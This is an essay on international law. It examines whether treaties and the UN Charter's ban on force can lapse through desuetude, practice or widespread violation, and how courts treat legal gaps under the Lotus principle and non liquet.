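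The International Court of Justice relied on such a practice in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes of the permanent members" for Security Council decisions on non-procedural matters. A first-time reader would probably take this to mean that a permanent member's abstention blocks a decision just as a vote against it does. South Africa, which was still governing Namibia after the UN had ended its right to do so, argued that the Council's request for the opinion was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The Court rejected the argument because the Council, including its permanent members, had for many years treated abstention as no bar to a decision, and UN members had generally accepted this.

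The permanent members were the states that stood to lose from this reading, because under it they could block a decision only by voting against it. But they had adopted it themselves, so the case is very different from one in which some states break a rule and others complain.

Some lawyers think the practice amended the Charter rather than just interpreting it. The Court did not say so, as the International Law Commission (2022) notes in the commentary to its 2018 conclusions. Amendment and interpretation can be hard to tell apart. In a 1962 dispute between Cambodia and Thailand over the temple of Preah Vihear, a treaty had put the border along the watershed, but a French map placed the temple on the Cambodian side. Thailand had not objected to the map when it had reason to, and the Court held that Thailand was bound by the line on the map, without deciding whether that line followed the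 watershed.

### Can practice amend a treaty?

In 1966 the International Law Commission proposed draft article 38, which said that the parties could modify a treaty by subsequent practice that established their agreement to do so. The Commission cited a 1963 arbitration between France and the United States, in which the arbitrators found that the two governments had modified an air transport agreement by the way they applied it. The practice would have to show that the parties as a whole agreed to the change, even if some of them had taken no active part in the practice.

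Governments were wary of letting subsequent practice modify a treaty. When the Asian-African legal committee, the forerunner of AALCO, discussed the draft, one view was that such practice was "too vague and uncertain a criterion". At the Vienna conference, states voted to delete the article that would have allowed it, by 53 votes to 15 with 26 abstentions.

The vote did not settle the law, and many writers have since argued that the states at Vienna only left the question out of the Convention, and that under customary law the parties can still modify a treaty by an agreed practice. International courts have been more cautious. The International Court of Justice has said that such a change "cannot be wholly precluded as a possibility in law", but it has never explicitly found that one had occurred, and usually reaches a similar result by interpreting the treaty broadly.

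The European Court of Human Rights has gone further. The European Convention on Human Rights originally allowed the death penalty. In 2010 the Court noted that all but two member states had signed a protocol abolishing it in all circumstances, all but three of the signatories had ratified the protocol, and states consistently observed a moratorium on executions. The Court took this as strong evidence that the states had amended the Convention. Kolb, writing about an earlier judgment on the same practice, thought it could also be seen as desuetude. The facts fit either label, because nearly every party had given up the death penalty and said so.

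When the International Law Commission returned to the subject in 2018, it presumed in Conclusion 7(3) that parties who agree on something about a treaty, or develop a practice under it, mean to interpret the treaty and not to amend it. It added that the possibility of amending a treaty by practice "has not been generally recognized". The Commission explained that informal change could bypass the treaty's own amendment procedure, create difficulties for domestic constitutions and make treaties less stable. But in its commentary it acknowledged some support in the cases for the view that an agreed practice can, in theory, modify a treaty.

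All this weakens the claim that violations can undo a treaty. The Commission hesitates to say that practice can amend a treaty even when all the parties agree on that practice. It therefore seems very doubtful that some of the parties could undo a treaty by breaking it while the rest protest.

### Custom that displaces a treaty

A new customary rule may also conflict with an older treaty. The clearest example is the 200-mile zone at sea. Under the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, every state could fish freely beyond the territorial sea, a narrow belt along the coast. In the 1970s more and more coastal states claimed control over fishing much further out. Other states resisted at first, and in 1974 the International Court of Justice held that Iceland could not enforce a 50-mile limit against British boats. But many of the states that had resisted soon claimed 200 miles themselves. In 1985,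 in a case between Libya and Malta, the Court accepted that the exclusive economic zone, which may extend up to 200 miles from the coast, had become part of customary law. A new UN convention that included the zone did not enter into force until 1994. Nobody had amended the 1958 Convention, but its parties could no longer rely on it to fish in one another's zones without permission.

This example gives Glennon some support, since the early claims went against the existing law and still helped to change it. But other states completed the change by accepting the claims and making the same ones themselves. They also replaced the old freedom to fish with a definite new rule about who controls the fish.

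The International Law Commission also considered an article on this kind of change. Its *Summary record of the 866th meeting* (1966) gives the draft as it then stood. The title listed a later treaty, subsequent practice and customary law as ways of modifying a treaty. The part on custom said that a new customary rule binding all the parties could modify a treaty. Britain objected that when a custom emerges is "an exceedingly difficult question", and that treaties should not change without the parties' consent. The United States conceded that the draft was accurate but feared disputes over what counted as custom.

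In *Sixth Report on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the Commission's rapporteur, Humphrey Waldock, found the argument from uncertainty weak. He reasoned that customary law plays a large part in international law despite its uncertainty, and that the question of how it affects treaties arises whether or not anyone drafts an article about it. But he accepted the point about consent. A few states often make a treaty precisely because they want rules among themselves that differ from general custom. If a new general custom automatically overrode their treaty, it would defeat that purpose.

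The Commission dropped the provision because, it said, the answer in any given case would depend largely on the circumstances and the parties' intentions, and the relation between custom and treaties was too complex for it to deal safely with only one aspect. There is therefore no official test for subsequent custom, but the debate suggests a rough one. The new rule must meet the usual requirements of general practice and acceptance as law, it must bind all the treaty's parties in their relations with one another, and the parties must not have intended their treaty to be an exception to it.

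A claim that custom has ended an entire treaty needs a good deal of evidence. In a 1977 arbitration with Britain over the seabed between the two countries, France argued that recent changes in the law of the sea had made all the 1958 Geneva conventions obsolete. The arbitrators found no convincing sign that the parties to the convention at issue, on the continental shelf, meant to treat it as ended.

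### How Glennon's version differs

Desuetude, subsequent practice and subsequent custom all require some kind of acceptance by the states concerned. Glennon does not treat acceptance as a separate requirement, because he infers it from the violations. According to the abstract of his 2005 article on how international rules die, excessive violation of a rule, whether in a treaty or in custom, replaces it with one that lets states act as they please.

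A ban can fall into disuse only if states do what it forbids. Doing nothing breaches a duty to send annual reports, but it complies with a ban on poison gas. Anyone who looks for desuetude in bans will therefore end up counting violations. Kolb recognises this but argues that lawyers should then treat the question as one about changing the law, which brings back the old problem of how a breach can turn into a new right. The answer depends partly on whether the states that break the rule claim a right to do so, and on how other states respond.

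Kolb criticises Glennon and others for claiming that the UN Charter's ban on force has lapsed, which he calls "false desuetude". He argues that they treat custom as if it consisted only of practice, and only of the practice of states that break the rule. They leave out the states that protest and the far more numerous occasions on which states comply. He adds that some governments declare a rule obsolete because they want it to be, hoping to influence everyone else.

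Glennon could answer that a government risks little by protesting and may condemn a violation one year and commit the same one the next. But a state that has never broken the rule and objects each time another state does has given fairly good evidence, through its conduct as well as its protests, that it still accepts the rule.

The two men also disagree about whether treaties and custom lapse in the same way. A customary rule consists of practice that states accept as law, so if both the practice and the acceptance disappear, nothing is left of the rule. Kolb thinks desuetude adds nothing here. A treaty is different because it exists as a formal act, which states conclude so that they don't have to depend on each other's changing habits. It can go unapplied for decades and still be in force, and it lapses only if a separate custom of abandoning it develops. So in Kolb's view, only treaties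 can fall into desuetude in the strict sense, and they are harder to lose than custom. That seems closer to what states want from treaties, since they would have much less reason to negotiate a text if disregard could undo it as easily as it undoes custom.

### Who decides that a treaty has ended?

Under Article 42(2) of the Vienna Convention, a treaty may end, or a party may leave it, only under the terms of the treaty or the Convention. The International Law Commission wrote this rule to protect the stability of treaties. It regarded a treaty remaining in force as "the normal state of things", which could be set aside only on the grounds listed in the Convention. These include the consent of all the parties, a material breach and a fundamental change of circumstances, but not widespread violation.

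If desuetude is a form of consent, it can fit within this rule, though imperfectly. Article 54 requires the parties to consult the other contracting states before they end a treaty by consent, and it is hard to see how they could consult on an agreement that none of them has voiced. If a separate customary rule ends unused treaties, as Kolb believes, Article 42(2) seems to exclude it. Glennon's account fits even less well, because it requires neither the parties' agreement nor a custom of abandoning the treaty.

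He has two possible replies. First, the Convention does not apply to treaties made before it took effect, including the UN Charter, except where it restates custom. Second, on his own theory, Article 42(2) binds states only for as long as they consent to it, so it cannot stop them from abandoning other rules. But he still has to account for the fact that states often take some trouble to leave treaties formally. In 1990, Austria no longer wanted to apply some military and aviation provisions in its State Treaty of 1955, the agreement that had restored its independence. It announced that the provisions were obsolete rather than plead desuetude, because it did not want to say that it had been ignoring or violating them. The powers that had guaranteed the treaty agreed.

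Article 60 raises a different problem, because it lets the injured parties choose whether to end a treaty after a material breach, and they may prefer to keep it. In the fishing example, suppose that three of the ten states regularly exceed their quotas. The other seven may want to keep the limits and claim compensation. If enough violations ended the rule automatically, the seven would lose that choice, and the three would escape the rule by breaking it. On Glennon's account, one state could not do this alone, but a large enough group of violators could.

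An injured state can also lose its right to end a treaty over a breach if it knows of the breach and carries on with the treaty as if nothing had happened. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* set out this rule, which became Article 45 of the Vienna Convention. The Commission wanted to prevent a government from saving up an old grievance until it wanted to leave for some other reason. So when a state keeps performing a treaty after a breach, its silence is evidence that it wants the treaty to continue. In the Austrian land case, Germany's silence was evidence of the opposite, because Germany had stopped treating the treaty as being in force.

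Article 45 applies only if the injured state knew the facts. Knowledge matters similarly when lawyers infer acceptance of a practice from silence, so a secret violation cannot show that the other parties have accepted it. It is less clear why secrecy should matter on Glennon's account, since a hidden breach is as good evidence as an open one of what the violator is prepared to do.

### How much violation is too much?

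If violations can end a rule, there must be some level of violation that ends it. Glennon calls this the "tipping point" and concedes that it is hard to find. He says lawyers face the same difficulty in deciding when an emerging custom has become binding.

Glennon is right that this is a general problem, and Waldock's answer to Britain supports him. If lawyers can accept not knowing exactly when a custom begins, they can probably accept not knowing exactly when a rule ends. But lawyers who identify a new custom can also consider what states claim and how others respond. On Glennon's account, the amount of violation has to decide the matter almost alone, so the problem is more serious if nobody can say how much violation is enough or how to measure it.

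Suppose that a fishing treaty has 100 parties and that, over 50 years, 15 of them break it a total of 60 times. By one count, 15 per cent of the parties have violated the treaty. We could instead count each party's compliance year by year, which gives 5,000 party-years. If each violation fell in a different party-year, the parties failed to comply in only 1.2 per cent of them. But compliance may have been easy in most of those years, because fish were plentiful and nobody wanted to exceed the quota. If a party had a strong reason to cheat on only 120 occasions, the violation rate is 50 per cent. We could also count tonnes of fish, in which case a few large fleets might matter more than all the other parties combined. Each figure measures something real, but Glennon's theory includes no rule for choosing among them.

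Until everyone agrees that a rule has passed the tipping point, each government will have to judge for itself. A government that wants to break the rule has an interest in claiming that the rule has passed that point, and each of its breaches brings the point closer. Governments that would prefer to keep the rule may also abandon it because they do not want to be the last to comply.

Some cases are clear even under a vague test. If 95 of the 100 parties had openly exceeded their quotas for decades and nobody had complained, it would be strange to insist that the treaty still bound them. But ordinary desuetude leads to the same result, because the parties' silence would show that they had accepted the end of the treaty. Glennon's test leads to a different result only where many states break a rule and many others still object, which is also where the location of the tipping point matters most.

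## Has the UN Charter's ban on force lapsed through violation?

Glennon developed his theory largely to explain what had happened to Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. The article bars UN members from threatening or using force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Franck, in *The Jus ad Bellum in the age of weapons of mass destruction*, gives two exceptions. Article 51 lets states respond with force "if an armed attack occurs" against a UN member, and the Security Council can authorise force. Lawyers also generally accept that a state may send troops into another country if that country's government requests it.

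### Franck and Henkin

The argument that the ban had failed predates Glennon's theory. In *Who Killed Article 2(4)?*, Thomas Franck (1970) reviewed 25 years of the use of force by Britain, France, India, North Korea, the Soviet Union and the United States. He concluded that national interest, especially the superpowers', had usually overridden the treaty.

Part of his explanation was that the Charter's drafters had been thinking of armies crossing borders, but many later conflicts began with infiltration and aid to rebels, so outsiders could not easily tell who had attacked whom. In 1958, for example, Lebanon complained that the United Arab Republic was arming its rebels. UN observers found little sign of large-scale infiltration, but the United States landed marines anyway. The superpowers had also stretched the Charter's exceptions. The United States treated communism in the Americas as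 a foreign threat that the region's states could act against together. In 1968 the Soviet Union defended its invasion of Czechoslovakia in similar terms, and *Pravda* wrote that Czechoslovakia was responsible to all the socialist states as well as to its own people.

Louis Henkin replied in the same journal in 1971 that reports of the rule's death were greatly exaggerated. He accepted much of Franck's account of the violations but thought that Franck had looked only at the failures. When a government decides against an invasion, there is usually no event to count. Henkin believed that traditional war between states had become less common, that governments no longer expected it in every dispute, and that even those that used force limited their aims because they knew it was unlawful. He admitted that no one could really measure this deterrence. That was the weak point of his reply, since fear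 of nuclear war could have produced the same restraint.

Franck later became more hopeful. In 2001, in *When, If Ever, May States Deploy Military Force*, he argued that the Charter system had survived the Security Council's paralysis by adapting. The Council had begun to authorise force without the standing troops the Charter had promised it, and states had gradually widened the right of self-defence. But the invasion of Iraq two years later made him fear for the rule again.

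### Glennon's case after Kosovo and Iraq

In 1999, without Security Council authorisation, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks to stop the country's campaign against Kosovo's Albanians. Glennon (2002), in *The Fog of Law*, called this a flagrant violation of the UN Charter by nineteen democracies with 780 million people. He described two coexisting systems, the rules on paper and what states actually did after weighing costs and benefits.

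Glennon also argued that the rules require restraint that no sensible government would show. On the usual reading of Article 51, a state may not strike first, so the United States would have had to wait for the bombs to fall at Pearl Harbor. A state also may not overthrow a government merely for sheltering terrorists, so Glennon considered the American war against the Taliban in 2001 unlawful under the International Court's reading. He cited Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which Israel carried out because it believed Iraq was building a weapon. But the Security Council condemned that raid, with American support, so the case also shows that other states were still applying the rule.

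In November 2002, Glennon wrote in *The New York Times* that attacking Iraq would not be unlawful, even without Security Council approval. After the invasion, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the attempt to govern the use of force by law had failed. According to the summary in *Wilson Quarterly*'s *UNdone* (2003), he blamed underlying geopolitical forces rather than the conduct of the United States or France.

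### What did he count?

As his main evidence, Glennon wrote that 126 of the UN's 189 members had fought 291 interstate conflicts between 1945 and 1999, and that more than 22 million people had died in them. He cited work by Monty Marshall of the Center for Systemic Peace, an American research organisation.

The word "interstate" is probably a mistake. The current edition of the Center for Systemic Peace's *Major Episodes of Political Violence* lists 334 episodes between 1946 and 2019, each with at least 500 deaths, including civil wars, ethnic violence and massacres. Of the 57 episodes that began in the 1970s, the Center classes only 13 as international. The list includes the Cultural Revolution, with half a million deaths, and the Khmer Rouge's killing of 1.5 million people in Cambodia, neither of which involved an attack on another state. The figure of 126 states may also be mistaken, because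 the list gives the countries where the fighting took place, not all those that took part.

However, taking out the civil wars would not leave an accurate count of violations. The Center classes the Korean and Vietnam wars as civil wars, along with the fighting in Cyprus in 1974, when Turkey invaded. Its threshold of 500 deaths excludes small raids like the one on the Iraqi reactor. And in a war between two states, one may be lawfully defending itself.

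Other researchers' totals are quite different. Gleditsch, Wallensteen and colleagues (2002), in *Armed Conflict 1946–2001*, counted 225 armed conflicts, internal and external, even though their threshold was only 25 battle deaths a year. *International armed conflict since 1945* (1991), a handbook that includes military interventions short of war, describes 269 international conflicts between 1945 and 1988 alone. So a figure near 291 may be about right if any foreign intervention counts, but Glennon's source does not seem to have measured that.

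Even 291 conflicts would be only five or six a year, and by 1999 there were nearly 18,000 pairs of UN members. Most of those pairs had nothing to fight over, so the low rate does not show that the rule restrained them. The trend is more informative. In *Global Conflict Trends*, the Center for Systemic Peace finds that warfare between states has tended to diminish since 1946, and that 2015 was the first year with none recorded. It cautions that modern air weapons let states attack from a distance while keeping deaths below its threshold for recording warfare.

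### The critics, and the elephant

Most of Glennon's critics accepted that states had often broken the rule. Anne-Marie Slaughter (2003), in *Misreading the Record*, replied that breaking a law, whether international or domestic, does not make it disappear. She also noted that in the 1990s the major powers used the Security Council to frame their response to every major crisis she listed except Kosovo, and that the United States had relied on the Charter to justify invading Iraq.

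Shortly before that invasion, the Geneva law professor Marcelo Kohen argued in *Is the U.S. Practice of Using Force Changing International Law?* (2003) that Glennon would have to show that a large and representative majority of states agreed with the American practice. Most did not, and among the permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain supported the American view on Iraq. Kohen thought that states that had stayed silent about earlier uses of force might have done so for political reasons and might still have considered them unlawful. He added that the ban is a *peremptory norm*, a rule from which states may not depart even by agreement. Under the Vienna Convention, only a later norm of the same rank can modify it. This last argument will not persuade Glennon, who thinks that all rules depend on continuing consent, but it makes his position harder to reconcile with the law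 as most states describe it.

Franck pressed a different objection in *Correspondence*, his 2006 exchange of letters with Glennon in the *American Journal of International Law*. Glennon complained that Franck treated anyone who pointed out the damage done by violations as an advocate of them. Glennon said he had once written an article on international law's failure to protect the elephant and had not expected readers to think he wanted elephants exterminated.

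Franck used Glennon's own 1990 article on the elephant against him. In it, Glennon described how poachers and governments broke the treaty against the ivory trade, and proposed reforms to strengthen it. He did not conclude that the treaty had lapsed and everyone was free to hunt. Why, then, should violations of the Charter mean that its ban on force has lapsed? Glennon could say that governments have far more at stake in decisions about war, so reform is less likely to work. That would be a reason to expect more violations, but it doesn't explain why violations should end one rule and not the other.

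Glennon recognised that a scholar who declares a rule dead may help to end it. He conceded at the close of his 2005 article, in a passage Anderson reproduces, that pretending a rule exists can sometimes prolong it for a while. But he thought the pretence would discredit international law in the long run, much as a government loses credibility by claiming intelligence it does not have. This answers the charge that he was recommending violations, though it also means that his verdict on Article 2(4) could affect whether the rule survives.

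### Does an excuse confirm the rule?

The International Court of Justice faced the problem of repeated violation in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had mined Nicaragua's harbours and supported the contras, rebels trying to overthrow its government. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, where Nicaragua was allegedly arming rebels. The Court could not apply the Charter directly because the United States had excluded disputes under multilateral treaties when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction. It therefore had to decide whether customary law contained a similar ban, and four decades of violations were an obvious argument that it did not.

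In paragraph 186 of its judgment, the Court held that a customary rule can survive violations if states treat them as breaches. When a violator appeals to an exception within the rule, the effect is "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the exception applies. Similarly, a driver who tells a police officer that he was rushing someone to hospital still acknowledges the speed limit.

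Glennon, who gives more weight to what states do than to what they say, found this argument circular, since a government might claim an exception just to avoid retaliation. In *The Fog of Law* he added that the Court had cited no state that observed the limits it placed on self-defence. He suspected that the Court avoided the subject because state practice would have shown that states did not observe them.

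He is right that an excuse is weak evidence of what the violator believes, but it may be better evidence of what other states believe. A government chooses an excuse that it expects others to accept, or at least to find hard to reject, and it would not need one if they thought any state could attack whenever it liked. So even an excuse that a cynical government invents is some evidence that other states accept the ban, although it is no evidence that the ban restrained that government.

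The Court faces a harder problem if states can describe almost any attack as self-defence, because the rule may then survive on paper while forbidding very little. In a footnote to his 2004 remarks, Glennon challenged lawyers who say that practice has widened Article 51 so that a state no longer has to wait for an armed attack. If years of violations can widen the exception, he asked, why can't they also end the ban? One answer is that governments have mostly claimed the wider exception and not a general freedom to use force. The United States, for example, claimed a right to strike terrorists and the states that harboured them, but not a right to annex Afghanistan. This answer becomes weaker, however, each time the exception grows.

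### The decline of conquest

Henkin could not show that the rule had prevented wars. Later researchers have looked for evidence in the history of conquests, which are easier to count than uses of force in general because they change borders.

*The Internationalists* (2017), by the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, argues that states began to give up conquest after the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which they renounced war as an instrument of policy. According to a review on the history site Bunk, Hathaway and Shapiro counted an average of one war of conquest every ten months between 1816 and 1928, but only one every four years in the past seven decades. The rate fell by almost four fifths even though the number of states increased greatly. The political scientist Mark Zacher had found in 2001 that about 80 per cent of territorial wars before 1945 ended with land changing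 hands, compared with 30 per cent of the forty or so since.

Dan Altman's more comprehensive data make the change look smaller. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945 states often started a war and then occupied a large area, whereas since then they have more often seized a small area and hoped to avoid a war. Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, makes the same case, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

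It is also unclear when the decline began. *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, a critique of Hathaway and Shapiro, notes that in their own data the area conquered per decade was already falling after the 1890s, long before the Pact. Their first period runs from 1816 to 1928, so its high average hides the decline towards the end. Conquest may have declined because the colonial powers had already taken most of what they could. In *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, Goettlich (2025) looks for restraint among nineteenth-century imperial powers, and so questions the common view that the norm against conquest came from the order built after 1945.

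If conquest did decline, the law is only one possible cause. Nuclear weapons appeared in the same year as the Charter and made war between great powers far more dangerous. They are a good explanation for the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, but a less convincing one for why borders also held in much of Latin America and Africa, where neither side in a dispute had them. American alliances may have protected some of the weaker states.

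Another explanation is that land has lost much of its value. A modern economy depends on skills, investment and trade, which an invader may destroy but could have benefited from peacefully as a trading partner. This might explain why states stopped trying to conquer entire neighbouring countries, but it fits the small seizures less well. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, found that neither the material value of the land nor the ethnicity of its people explained most of the escalation since 1945. They argue that those who seize land often want to be seen doing so, and that careerism within militaries is often a cause.

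In *The Return of Conquest?*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022) credits the norm against taking territory for the decline of conquest, and points out that the United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but left their borders alone. The evidence seems to show only that a rule against annexation has probably had some practical force, together with nuclear deterrence and economic change. But Article 2(4) forbids all aggressive force, including bombing and regime change, and the decline of conquest is poor evidence that states have given those up, because many may still use force without keeping the land.

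### From Ukraine to Venezuela

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was an attempt at conquest on the old scale. President Putin cited Article 51 in the speech announcing it. In March, the UN General Assembly deplored the aggression by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. In October, after Russia had claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions, the Assembly rejected the annexations by 143 votes to 5. Three months after the invasion began, Ginsburg (2022) returned to the question Franck had asked in 1970, in *Article 2(4) and Authoritarian International Law*.

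Support later fell. In February 2025 a resolution on the war passed by 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions, and the United States voted against it alongside Russia. A year later another passed by 107 to 12, with 51 abstentions, including the United States. These votes measure support for Article 2(4) only indirectly, because the later resolutions were also about how to end the war, and some governments may have abstained to encourage negotiations. Governments also give up little by voting. Sanctions on Russia are better evidence of support than votes or speeches, because the states that imposed them have also suffered economic losses.

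The United States has itself used force several times since. In June 2025 it bombed Iran's nuclear sites, days after Israel began attacking the country. It told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence and aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. In January 2026, American forces struck Venezuela, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The American ambassador to the UN described this as a law enforcement operation. At the end of February, the United States and Israel began a much larger bombing campaign against Iran, which Israel called pre-emptive.

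The excuse for the first attack on Iran fits paragraph 186 of the *Nicaragua* judgment, though it stretches the exception a long way. The one for Venezuela fits less well. The United States avoided claiming a right to make war by calling the raid law enforcement, but arresting a suspect abroad is not among the Charter's exceptions. President Trump told *The New York Times* that month that he did not need international law. If governments regularly spoke that way and gave no legal defence, the Court's reasoning would no longer apply.

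Even the rule's defenders have become more pessimistic. In 2025 Hathaway wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the norms against the use of force were collapsing. Her description is now closer to Glennon's, though she regards the collapse as a catastrophe that states should resist, while he treated it as a fact that the law should recognise.

Counting violations will probably not settle whether the ban has lapsed. Opinio Juris' *The Death of a Customary Rule of International Law* discusses whether a rule that most states ignore would still bind the minority that keep it. Article 2(4) is almost the reverse case, because most states attack nobody in any given year, while some of the most powerful states attack others.

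Someone who agrees with Glennon should change their mind if states began to accept real losses to uphold the rule against their friends as well as their rivals. It would also count against Glennon's view if records showed that governments had given up tempting and safe attacks because their lawyers or allies said they were illegal. Someone who agrees with Henkin should change their mind if violators stopped offering legal excuses and other states stopped asking for them, or if governments with no stake in a conquest began to accept it as lawful.

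The end of the war in Ukraine may provide some of this evidence. The United States refused for half a century to recognise the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state signs it because of unlawful force. Glennon's account will be harder to defend if most states keep refusing to recognise Russia's annexations, even when trade and diplomacy would be easier without the dispute, while Henkin's will be harder to defend if they accept Russia's title because Russia holds the land.

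## What does the law say where no rule survives or none was made?

If Glennon were right that the ban on force has lapsed, lawyers would still have to work out what law now applies to an invasion. They face the same problem when a state does something that governments did not foresee when they wrote the existing treaties. One answer is that a state may do whatever no rule forbids. Another is that the law has no answer, and that a court should say so if asked. Lawyers call such a finding a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear".

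A court might make this finding for two reasons. The law may have a gap, so that even a judge who knew every treaty and custom would find nothing that settled the case. Or the law may contain an answer that the judge cannot establish, perhaps because states' practice is contradictory. Most of the legal questions about Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, are of the second kind. Glennon (2013), in *The Road Ahead*, asks whether the operation was a use of force under Article 2(4), whether it was an armed attack that entitled Iran to defend itself, and whether the people who carried it out were combatants. Rules exist on all these matters, but lawyers are unsure how they apply to computer code.

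### The *Lotus* case

In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. The two governments took their dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule allowing it to try a foreigner for acts on the high seas. Turkey replied that it could try him unless a rule forbade it.

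In 1927 the Court ruled for Turkey by its President's casting vote, after the judges had split six to six. It reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own free will, and concluded: "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." Lawyers drew from this the *Lotus* principle, that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. That freedom ends when states make a rule. The parties to the 1958 Convention on the High Seas agreed that after a collision only the ship's flag state or the accused person's own state could prosecute, so Turkey would have lost under that rule on the same facts.

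A legal system that contains this principle has no gaps, because an act is unlawful if a rule prohibits it and lawful if none does. A judge may still be unable to tell whether a prohibition exists. One way to read the Court's sentence about presuming restrictions is that a doubtful prohibition counts as no prohibition. On that reading, the judge can decide those cases too, always in favour of the state that acted.

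Morita (2017), in *The Issue of Lacunae in International Law and Non Liquet Revisited*, finds the principle in several later decisions. In the *Nicaragua* case, for instance, the United States cited Nicaragua's military build-up as a sign of aggressive intent. The Court replied that no rules limit a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. Morita also gives a practical reason for the principle. If states needed permission for everything new, the first country to launch a satellite or broadcast across a border would have broken the law.

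### Silence and permission

Morita's satellite is a good argument against a rule that forbids everything the law does not expressly allow, but it doesn't show that the law *permits* whatever it leaves out. The rules of chess don't give players a right to hum just because they don't forbid it. Quane (2014), in *Silence in International Law*, describes two theorists, Ilmar Tammelo and Jörg Kammerhofer, who hold that if states never dealt with a matter, they neither forbade nor allowed it, and it lies outside international law altogether. To get from "no rule forbids it" to "the law permits it", we need a further rule to that effect, and the critics deny that international law contains one. The proof that the law has no gaps therefore works only for someone who already accepts the *Lotus* principle.

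The principle also does not resolve conflicts between two states' freedoms. Before any rule exists on the matter, a coastal state may be free to close the waters off its shore, and a foreign fleet may be free to fish in them. If a court rules only that both are free to act, it has not decided which must give way.

States disagree about the *Lotus* principle. In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised on whether Kosovo's declaration of independence complied with international law. Quane found that Austria, Denmark and Germany had relied on the principle in their written statements, while others, including Cyprus and Romania, thought the declaration needed a clear legal basis. The Court held that the declaration broke no rule, but added that an act that breaks no rule is not necessarily the exercise of a right. Judge Bruno Simma objected that the Court had treated the lack of a prohibition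 as permission, when the law might be deliberately neutral.

### The *Nuclear Weapons* opinion

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". Some governments objected to the word "permitted", arguing that states need no permission. The Court thought the wording made no difference in this case, since the nuclear powers did not dispute that the law restricted them.

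The International Court of Justice gave its answer in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). According to the United Nations summary, all fourteen judges agreed that no rule specifically authorises nuclear weapons, and they found by eleven votes to three that no rule prohibits them comprehensively. They all agreed that any use must comply with the UN Charter and with humanitarian law, which limits how armies fight. Most rules of humanitarian law are older than nuclear weapons, but the Court held that they apply to weapons of every kind, including future ones. It did not extend the treaties against poison to nuclear weapons, because states had always understood those treaties to cover weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate.

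The judges then split seven to seven over paragraph 2E, which passed on President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote. The paragraph says that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that the Court "cannot conclude definitively" whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. The Court cited both the current state of the law and the facts available to it. No government had shown, for example, that anyone could use a small nuclear weapon without the war escalating. So the Court seems to have found uncertainty in the law rather than a gap.

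The seven opponents had different reasons. Three thought the weapons unlawful "in any circumstances whatsoever", as Weeramantry put it. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who agreed with him, wrote that the Assembly's question came down to whether a state's need to defend itself could be reconciled with the survival of the human species and, if not, which should give way. Shigeru Oda thought the Court should have declined the request. Stephen Schwebel found it astounding that the Court had no view on the supreme issue of the age, and said it would have done better not to give an advisory opinion at all.

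Judge Rosalyn Higgins called the paragraph in effect a *non liquet*. She thought it inconsistent because the Court had rejected suggestions that the question was too vague to answer, but then left the most important part unanswered. She also noticed that the paragraph left open whether a nuclear strike could be lawful even if it violated humanitarian law, which the nuclear powers themselves had not claimed. This is probably the most damaging objection, because it means the Court, by being cautious, cast doubt on a point that nobody had disputed.

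Vladlen Vereshchetin, who voted for the paragraph, replied in a declaration, which Morita quotes, that nobody can blame the Court for being indecisive where the law is inconclusive. He wrote that in an advisory case the Court should report a gap without trying to fill it.

The judges disagreed about what they had left open. Gilbert Guillaume argued that states remain free where the law is silent, so the Court had implicitly recognised nuclear deterrence as lawful. Bedjaoui insisted that it had not. Only someone who accepts Guillaume's premise, the *Lotus* principle, will take the Court's inability to decide as permission.

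The opinion was not binding, and the narrow vote made it less persuasive. *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases* points out that a decision usually has more influence the larger its majority, and this majority was the smallest possible.

### Must a court always answer?

Higgins's objection continued an argument from the 1950s. Hersch Lauterpacht, whose views on consent Glennon also uses, maintained in 1958 that the law forbids courts to declare a *non liquet*. He called this one of the "most undisputably established rules" of international law, and his evidence was that courts and arbitrators had always managed to decide. Lawyers had certainly long wanted to avoid a *non liquet*. In 1875 the Institute of International Law proposed that arbitrators should not be allowed to refuse to decide because the law was unclear. In 1920 several of the lawyers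 drafting the Permanent Court's Statute wanted it to include "general principles of law", which judges could take from national legal systems if treaties and custom supplied no rule.

Lauterpacht therefore also believed that the law was complete, though he opposed the *Lotus* principle. He thought a judge who finds no rule should work one out. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged land in Washington State, and the arbitrators found no earlier international decision on air pollution. They borrowed from the US Supreme Court's decisions in disputes between American states, and held that no country may let its territory be used to cause serious damage by fumes in another. If they had stopped after finding no prohibition, Canada would have been free to let the fumes continue.

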